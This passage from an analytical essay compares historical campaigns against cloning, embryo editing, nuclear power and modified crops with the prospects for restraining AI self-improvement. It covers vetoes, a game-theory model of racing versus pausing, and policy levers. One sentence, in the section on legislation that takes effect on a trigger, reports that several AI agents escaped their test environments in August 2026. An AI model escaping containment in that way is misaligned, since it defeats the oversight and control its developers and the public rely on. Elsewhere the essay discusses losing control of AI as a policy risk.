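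Evidence of safety could not have settled objections to human cloning the way it settled those to recombinant DNA. When a 2001 poll asked opponents why they objected, about a third cited their religious beliefs and only 14% said the technology was dangerous, according to Gallup. More people also disapproved of cloning on moral grounds than supported banning it. Gallup concluded from its review of the polls that Americans were not overwhelmingly willing to ban human cloning forever or to shut down all research on it.

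Congress was divided over which kinds of cloning to ban. Reproductive cloning would produce a baby. In therapeutic cloning, scientists would create a cloned embryo, take stem cells from it for research or treatment, and destroy it. Opponents of abortion wanted to ban both, while many supporters of medical research wanted to ban only reproductive cloning. Abortion opponents rejected the narrower ban because it would have let scientists create cloned embryos only if they never let the embryos develop.

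This can defeat even a huge majority. Suppose 45 of 100 senators want to ban all cloning, 45 want to ban only reproductive cloning, and 10 want no ban. Ninety senators then want to outlaw reproductive cloning. But if each group of 45 would rather have no law than the other group's bill, neither bill gets more than 45 votes. Something similar happened in Congress. The House passed a full ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate did not act on either. Spivak and colleagues list further attempts up to 2015.

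The public could not settle the dispute because its own views conflicted. Gallup's *Cloning Humans Turn Off Most Americans* found that most people opposed both kinds of cloning, but a majority supported medical research with embryonic stem cells, which might come to depend on therapeutic cloning. Hope of a cure could win votes even where people opposed cloning, as in 2004, when Californians approved $3 billion of state funding for stem cell research.

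### What restrained cloning instead

Congress found it much easier to withhold money. Since 1996 a provision called the Dickey-Wicker Amendment has barred federal funds for research that creates or destroys human embryos, including cloned ones. It is a rider, a condition attached to a spending bill, so a president could remove it only by vetoing the whole bill, which Spivak and colleagues say rarely happens over a scientific provision. A rider lasts only a year, but Congress has renewed this one every year since. It doesn't restrict private funding, which researchers used to isolate human embryonic stem cells in 1998.

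States also acted, and by 2017 as many as 17 of them, along with Puerto Rico, had banned human cloning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve trials of new treatments, announced in 1998 that nobody could legally try to clone a person without its permission.

Spivak and colleagues doubt that a federal ban was needed, since market forces and professional norms seem to have been enough. Those norms certainly meant that cloning a person could end a scientist's career, but the technique was also very unreliable. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals died before birth or soon after. Few people wanted a cloned child, and fewer would have accepted those odds. Cloning is therefore a weak test of whether norms can hold back something that is easy to do and widely wanted.

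### Embryo editing and He Jiankui

Gene editing was a harder test of public fear, because it might spare a child an inherited disease. In 2015 Chinese scientists reported the first use of the new editing tools on human embryos, which could not have developed into babies. That December, Congress used a rider to a spending bill to stop the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Starting one requires the FDA's approval, so the rider works as a ban. Laboratories can still edit embryos with private money if nobody implants them.

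There had been no public campaign for the rider, and scientific bodies were still debating the question. A month later, STAT and Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The Public and Genetic Editing, Testing, and Therapy* (2016) described Americans' views on genetic technologies, including editing of this kind, as mixed. In a 2018 Pew survey, 72% thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth, but only 19% thought it appropriate to do so to make the baby more intelligent. 65% said that testing on human embryos to develop the technique would be taking technology too far. A few legislators had obtained a stricter rule than a majority clearly wanted, without drawing public attention to the subject.

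In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. There were safer ways to protect them, and the edits did not exactly match the natural mutation he was trying to copy. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited such pregnancies but set no clear penalty. Other scientists almost everywhere condemned the experiment, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. The court found that he and two collaborators had forged ethical review documents.

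The case showed that professional norms could not stop a determined scientist with money and a willing clinic. Several American researchers knew of his plans, and some advised him against them, but none went public in time. The punishment may have done more than the norms to deter others. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021, and no other scientist is known to have repeated the experiment over the next few years. Demand remains, though, and by 2025 companies in the United States were raising private money for research on embryo editing, which they said was aimed at preventing inherited disease.

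## Which conditions decided these cases, and does AI meet them?

Public fear usually held a technology back where developers needed permission and people could get most of its benefits another way. AI companies need no permission to do research, and the American government fears a foreign rival. AI has already had alarming incidents and public quarrels among experts, but such incidents and quarrels made no consistent difference in the earlier cases.

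### The cases side by side

In this table, a veto is local if a town, region or court could use it, and national if a parliament, a regulator, a national government or the voters in a referendum could. A substitute is another way of getting most of the benefit. Historians could dispute several entries, especially the ones marked "partly".

| Case | Restrained? | Visible harm | Veto open to opponents | Substitute | Military rival | Experts or firms divided | Cost or technical trouble | Party took up the cause |
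|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, US | No | No | None | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open-air nuclear tests | Yes | Yes | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| US missiles in Western Europe | No | No | National | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reactors, US | Yes, largely by cost | No | Local | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reactor, Austria | Yes | No | National | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
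| Reactors, Sweden | Partly | Yes | National | Partly | No | Yes | Later | Yes |
| Reactors, Germany | Yes | Yes | Local | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reactors, France | No | Yes | None | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Recombinant DNA, US | Briefly | No | Local | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Modified crops, EU | Yes | No | National | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Modified crops, US | No | No | None | Yes | No | No | No | No |
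| Human cloning, US | Yes | No | National | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Edited embryos, US | Yes | No | National | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| AI, 2026 | Not so far | Partly | Local | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |

Seven of the historical technologies were restrained and four were not, leaving out Sweden and recombinant DNA, where restraint was partial or brief. Opponents had a veto in six of the seven but only one of the four, the missiles in Western Europe. That is the clearest difference in the table, although unused vetoes are easier to miss. France's president could have cancelled more reactors, for example, but François Mitterrand stopped only one plant.

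The outcome also depends on which side deadlock favours. Deadlock over genetically modified crops favoured opponents in Europe, where planting needed approval, and developers in the United States, where a ban needed a new law.

All seven restrained technologies had a substitute, such as underground tests, coal or ordinary maize. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin made a similar point around 1980 in *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, published in *Resources*. Countries with their own gas or oil had planned small nuclear programmes and were more receptive to public worry. She also thought that only countries without a reactor industry could still give up nuclear power, but Germany later did so despite having one.

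Two of the four failures and one of the seven successes involved a military rival. That success was the treaty banning open-air nuclear tests, which also bound the Soviet Union. Opponents of the hydrogen bomb failed even though nobody had a workable design in January 1950. Truman feared that Soviet physicists might find one first.

Visible harm does not explain the outcomes well. Chernobyl frightened people in both France and Germany, but the outcomes there differed, and Austria rejected its reactor before any famous accident. Whether experts were divided explains the outcomes no better, since all eight advisers at the 1949 meeting on the hydrogen bomb opposed developing it and were overruled.

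A party's support matters more among the nuclear power cases than across all the cases in the table. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a study of Western Europe, Müller, Thurner and Schulze find that established parties changed their nuclear policies when government office was at stake. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, which compares polls, protests and Green parties, argues that neither a critical public nor large protests were enough to change policy.

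Thirteen cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one condition, because seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways. The cases also influenced one another. Chernobyl, for example, affected reactor policy in several countries.

### Do famous cases give the wrong impression?

These cases are well known because people fought over them. David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, drew on similarly prominent disputes for his book, which The Regulatory Review summarises in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012). He argues that Europe overtook the United States as the stricter regulator of health and environmental risks after about 1990, for three reasons. Public alarm became more frequent and intense in Europe. American Republicans turned against new regulation, while European conservatives often supported it. The legal standards of evidence also diverged, so that European officials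 could restrict a technology whose risks were uncertain, while American agencies increasingly had to justify new rules with a formal risk assessment.

Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, reply that Vogel generalised from well-known disputes. They had compared American and European regulation of 100 representative risks between 1970 and 2004. The two were equally cautious throughout on a third of the risks, and only 5% fitted Vogel's pattern of the two sides changing places. The United States was stricter on tobacco, fine-particle pollution and mad cow disease. Wiener and colleagues were defending their own book against Vogel's, but a representative sample is better evidence of an overall trend than a few chosen disputes. They attribute the differences to particular crises and institutions, so Europe's cautious policy on crops would not necessarily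 lead to a cautious one on AI.

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, worries about the opposite bias. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas argues that people remember the weapons governments built and forget the ones they abandoned, so they underestimate how often restraint happens. The abandoned projects include radiological "death dust", a proposed 10-gigaton bomb and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases but says many need further analysis.

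Many of these projects probably ended for reasons unrelated to public fear. A 10-gigaton bomb had no obvious military use, and the electric cars of a century ago, another of Maas's examples, had poor batteries. Maas attributes only a few cases to concerns such as risk, treaty commitments or public pressure. The list therefore supports the claim that governments can turn down a powerful technology more than the claim that voters can make them do so.

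AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* looks for cases where somebody gave up a large benefit, and studies nuclear power, geoengineering to cool the climate and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. The research group thinks social norms can be very powerful when regulation supports them. For example, a drug company that had infected volunteers with Covid against the rules might have lost its standing among doctors as well as being fined. AI Impacts also observes that regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, so they lean towards refusing.

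AI Impacts' biggest doubt about these cases is that it is often unclear who could have benefited. American nuclear reactors are a good example. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) attributes most of their decline to changing safety rules, and reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. But orders had already collapsed by 1975 as demand for electricity slowed, and a utility with too many power stations gave up little by not building another.

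### How AI compares

Opponents of AI can block data centres locally. City Journal mentions a protest that stopped one planned for New Brunswick, New Jersey, and voters elsewhere rejected others in November. But companies don't need planning permission for the research done inside these buildings. At the national level, deadlock favours developers because any limit would need a new law. The same is true of genetically modified crops in the United States. If a regulator had to approve each new frontier model, models would be blocked by default, and if AI Impacts is right about regulators' incentives, the regulator would also lean towards caution.

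Whether AI has a substitute depends on who needs it. During a pause, a business could keep using the models it already has and would miss only the improvements, but a government that wants to stay ahead of China has no such alternative.

Cost is not yet restraining AI. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Maas adds that projects were easier to abandon when they offered no profit along the way and belonged to a single institution. Several companies are developing AI, and they sell each model while they work on the next. A shortage of electricity or a fall in share prices could change their plans quickly. People might then credit public opposition for a slowdown that had financial causes, as they did with American reactors.

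AI does meet the conditions that only weakly distinguished one outcome from another. The break-in at Hugging Face was a visible incident, though mild compared with Chernobyl. The heads of leading companies disagree in public about whether to slow down. Democrats have taken up opposition to data centres, but only a few of them campaign against AI self-improvement. Established parties might still change their position if they expected it to win them office, as they did on nuclear power.

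### Could self-interest lead rivals to pause?

The usual argument from rivalry is that each country would keep developing AI whatever the other did. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that a ban on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He cited Alibaba as an example of the competition, because its head had announced a plan to develop superintelligence by investing more than $53 billion.

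*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a pause can be in each country's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth nothing if the winner takes everything. Racing carries a 15% risk that the winner loses control of its AI. If that happens, both states lose *C*. *C* can be greater than 1, so losing control can be worse than losing the race.

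Putting two equally capable states into their formulas, with the low uncertainty the paper uses for its first scenario, gives three ranges.

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other does and to race if the other does. The outcome depends on trust.
- If *C* is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If one state is ahead, it becomes readier to pause, while the one behind is more tempted to race and overtake it.

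The third range depends on the model's generous assumption that a state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18% chance of reaching superintelligence first. If the pausing state is instead certain to lose, and the rival is already racing, pausing is worth −0.15*C* and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*. The rival exposes both states to the danger anyway, so racing is better by 0.425 however large *C* is, and the argument from rivalry is right on this point.

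A mutual pause does better under the same harsh assumption. Keeping the agreement is worth 0.5, since each state has an even chance of eventually winning safely. Breaking it is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is less than 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 2.3. A government that put the risk of losing control at 15% would not need to fear catastrophe very much to keep the agreement, but one that put it at 1% would break the agreement unless *C* exceeded 49. The main disagreement is therefore about how likely a loss of control is and whether each side could check that the other had paused.

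Compliance with an AI slowdown would be difficult to check. In the nuclear test talks, Kennedy was willing to consider five or six inspections a year, but Khrushchev would accept only two or three, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The two leaders settled for banning the explosions that each side could detect from a distance. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a new model may look much like one updating a search engine.

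Roussel and colleagues also argue that fear of losing control is rising, which would make a pause more likely. Much of their evidence dates from 2023, including two open letters, a YouGov poll and President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. Americans' concern, as measured by Pew, has stayed level since then, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that there currently seems to be little strategic room for a pause, and that electoral interests can override a country's long-term interests.

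Public pressure could make leaders act as if *C* were higher, because a leader who ignored the danger might lose office. But if only American voters applied pressure, only the American government would have a stronger reason to pause. The model implies that pressure in one country is most useful for starting negotiations and much less useful for sustaining a pause by that country alone.

### How long it took from alarm to limit

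Even when the conditions were favourable, limits often took years.

| First alarm | Limit | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper story in Cambridge, Massachusetts, June 1976 | City moratorium, July 1976 | 0.1 |
| First report of edited human embryos, April 2015 | US budget rider, December 2015 | 0.7 |
| Scientists' letter on recombinant DNA, July 1974 | Federal guidelines, June 1976 | 1.9 |
| Modified soya reaches Europe, autumn 1996 | Five governments block approvals, June 1999 | 2.7 |
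| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Italy's last reactors closed, 1990 | 4 |
| NATO's missile decision, December 1979 | INF Treaty, December 1987 | 8.0 |
| Castle Bravo test, March 1954 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 9.4 |
| Site occupation at Wyhl, February 1975 | German phase-out law, 2002 | 27 |

The median of these eight lags is 3.4 years. This understates the typical lag, because the table leaves out the campaigns that never got a limit. Adding four of them (the hydrogen bomb, French reactors, American crops and a federal law on cloning) raises the median to nearly nine years.

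If the alarm over self-improvement began with Amodei's essay in September 2026, a binding limit would come in early 2030 after a lag of 3.4 years, or in 2035 after a lag of nine. Americans elect their next Congress in November 2028, about two years and two months after the essay, and only three of the eight limits came that quickly. In Cotra's naive extrapolation, superintelligence arrives by late 2027, and only two of the limits came quickly enough to be in place by then.

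The result depends on the starting date. If we count from the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the shorter lag has already passed and the longer one ends around the start of 2032. If Dean Ball is right that AI will change the world gradually, either delay might be tolerable.

None of the three fastest limits needed its own act of Congress. A city council used its power over local safety, a funding agency set conditions on its grants, and legislators added a sentence to a spending bill. Germany's reversal after the Fukushima accident took only about four months, but the country already had a timetable to return to.

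### What could act faster than a new law

A budget rider is the quickest tool Congress has, but it would not work the same way on AI. The rider on edited embryos works as a ban only because starting such a pregnancy already required the FDA's approval. AI companies use private money and do not need anyone's approval, so Congress would have to create a licence requirement before it could use a rider to block licences.

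A president can act in days through an executive order. Biden's October 2023 order required developers to share safety test results with the government, but it lasted only 15 months. Trump opposes a slowdown and could be in office until January 2029.

Courts can also stop a project quickly if a law gives them grounds. Nelkin describes how West German judges used the country's atomic law to impose what amounted to a moratorium on reactors until the government solved the problem of nuclear waste. American judges have no comparable statute that makes AI research conditional on proof of safety. They also generally require a plaintiff to show an actual or imminent injury, which is easier for someone an AI system has already harmed than for someone who fears the next system.

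States often act first when Congress is deadlocked. Vogel found that California and other states copied many European rules, and that international companies adopted some of them for all their products. A state law could apply directly to the AI laboratories in San Francisco, but Trump's order against state AI rules makes such a law legally riskier, and the laboratories could move some research elsewhere.

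Companies can act before any government does, as British supermarkets did with genetically modified food, and it cost them little. But an AI laboratory that slowed down alone could lose its best customers and researchers to a competitor, which is why Amodei proposed that laboratories slow down together. Companies that expect a limit may also hurry to finish their work first, much as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union rushed to carry out nuclear tests in the weeks before their 1958 moratorium.

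Legislators could save time by passing a law before they need it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) argues that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee very powerful AI, so they should start before such AI exists but avoid heavy regulation for now. One of its proposals is a rule that takes effect only when a set condition is met. In its example, the rule begins a month after the commerce secretary finds that software can check compliance accurately for no more than $10,000 per model. The institute admits that an unwilling administration could delay that finding.

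The same design could tie a limit on self-improvement to a measured rate of progress. But the best measurements come from inside the companies, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In August 2026, after several AI agents had escaped their test environments, a LawAI director called for mandatory incident reports and more visibility into how companies use models internally. A trigger based on the pace of research would need similar disclosure.

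### How pressure could miss its target

Legislators can satisfy a worried public with a law that changes little. The House passed its nuclear freeze resolution in 1983 and then voted to pay for a new missile. Wiener and colleagues found a similar gap between Europe's cautious rhetoric and its regulations. On AI, Congress could require companies to publish safety plans without setting standards for their contents. If public demand for regulation falls as government regulates more, such a law might reduce the pressure for a stronger one.

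In June, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, warned against the temptation to propose "something—anything" about AI, because it was concerned about bad regulation of a fast-changing market. People who want a slowdown also have reason to worry about bad regulation, because a hasty law can use up the political attention that a better one would need.

Pressure can also move work out of public view. The test ban made underground explosions routine, and the United States carried out 815 of its 1,032 tests underground, according to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty still slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

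For AI, the equivalent would be a laboratory that stopped releasing its strongest models but used them internally to develop better ones. The public would see fewer new products and might conclude that progress had slowed. AI Impacts found that limits on the use of most technologies also slow their development, because builders learn from each plant they finish. Using AI to improve AI may be an exception, since a laboratory can learn a lot by using a model in its own research. The laboratory would lose revenue and outside feedback but could keep much of its speed.

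Legislators are most likely to restrict the uses of a technology that voters notice. Europe kept genetically modified crops out of its fields but imported modified soya for animal feed, which shoppers never saw. Rules on chatbots for children, faked videos or data-centre noise could be worthwhile without restricting AI self-improvement. Higher electricity charges would slow it a little by making experiments more expensive.

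A limit can also do harm elsewhere, even if it works as intended. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, because power stations burned more coal. A pause on AI might delay medical treatments. Unlike the choice between reactors and coal, though, a decision to pause AI would involve weighing that harm against a catastrophe that has never happened and whose probability experts put anywhere from negligible to very high.
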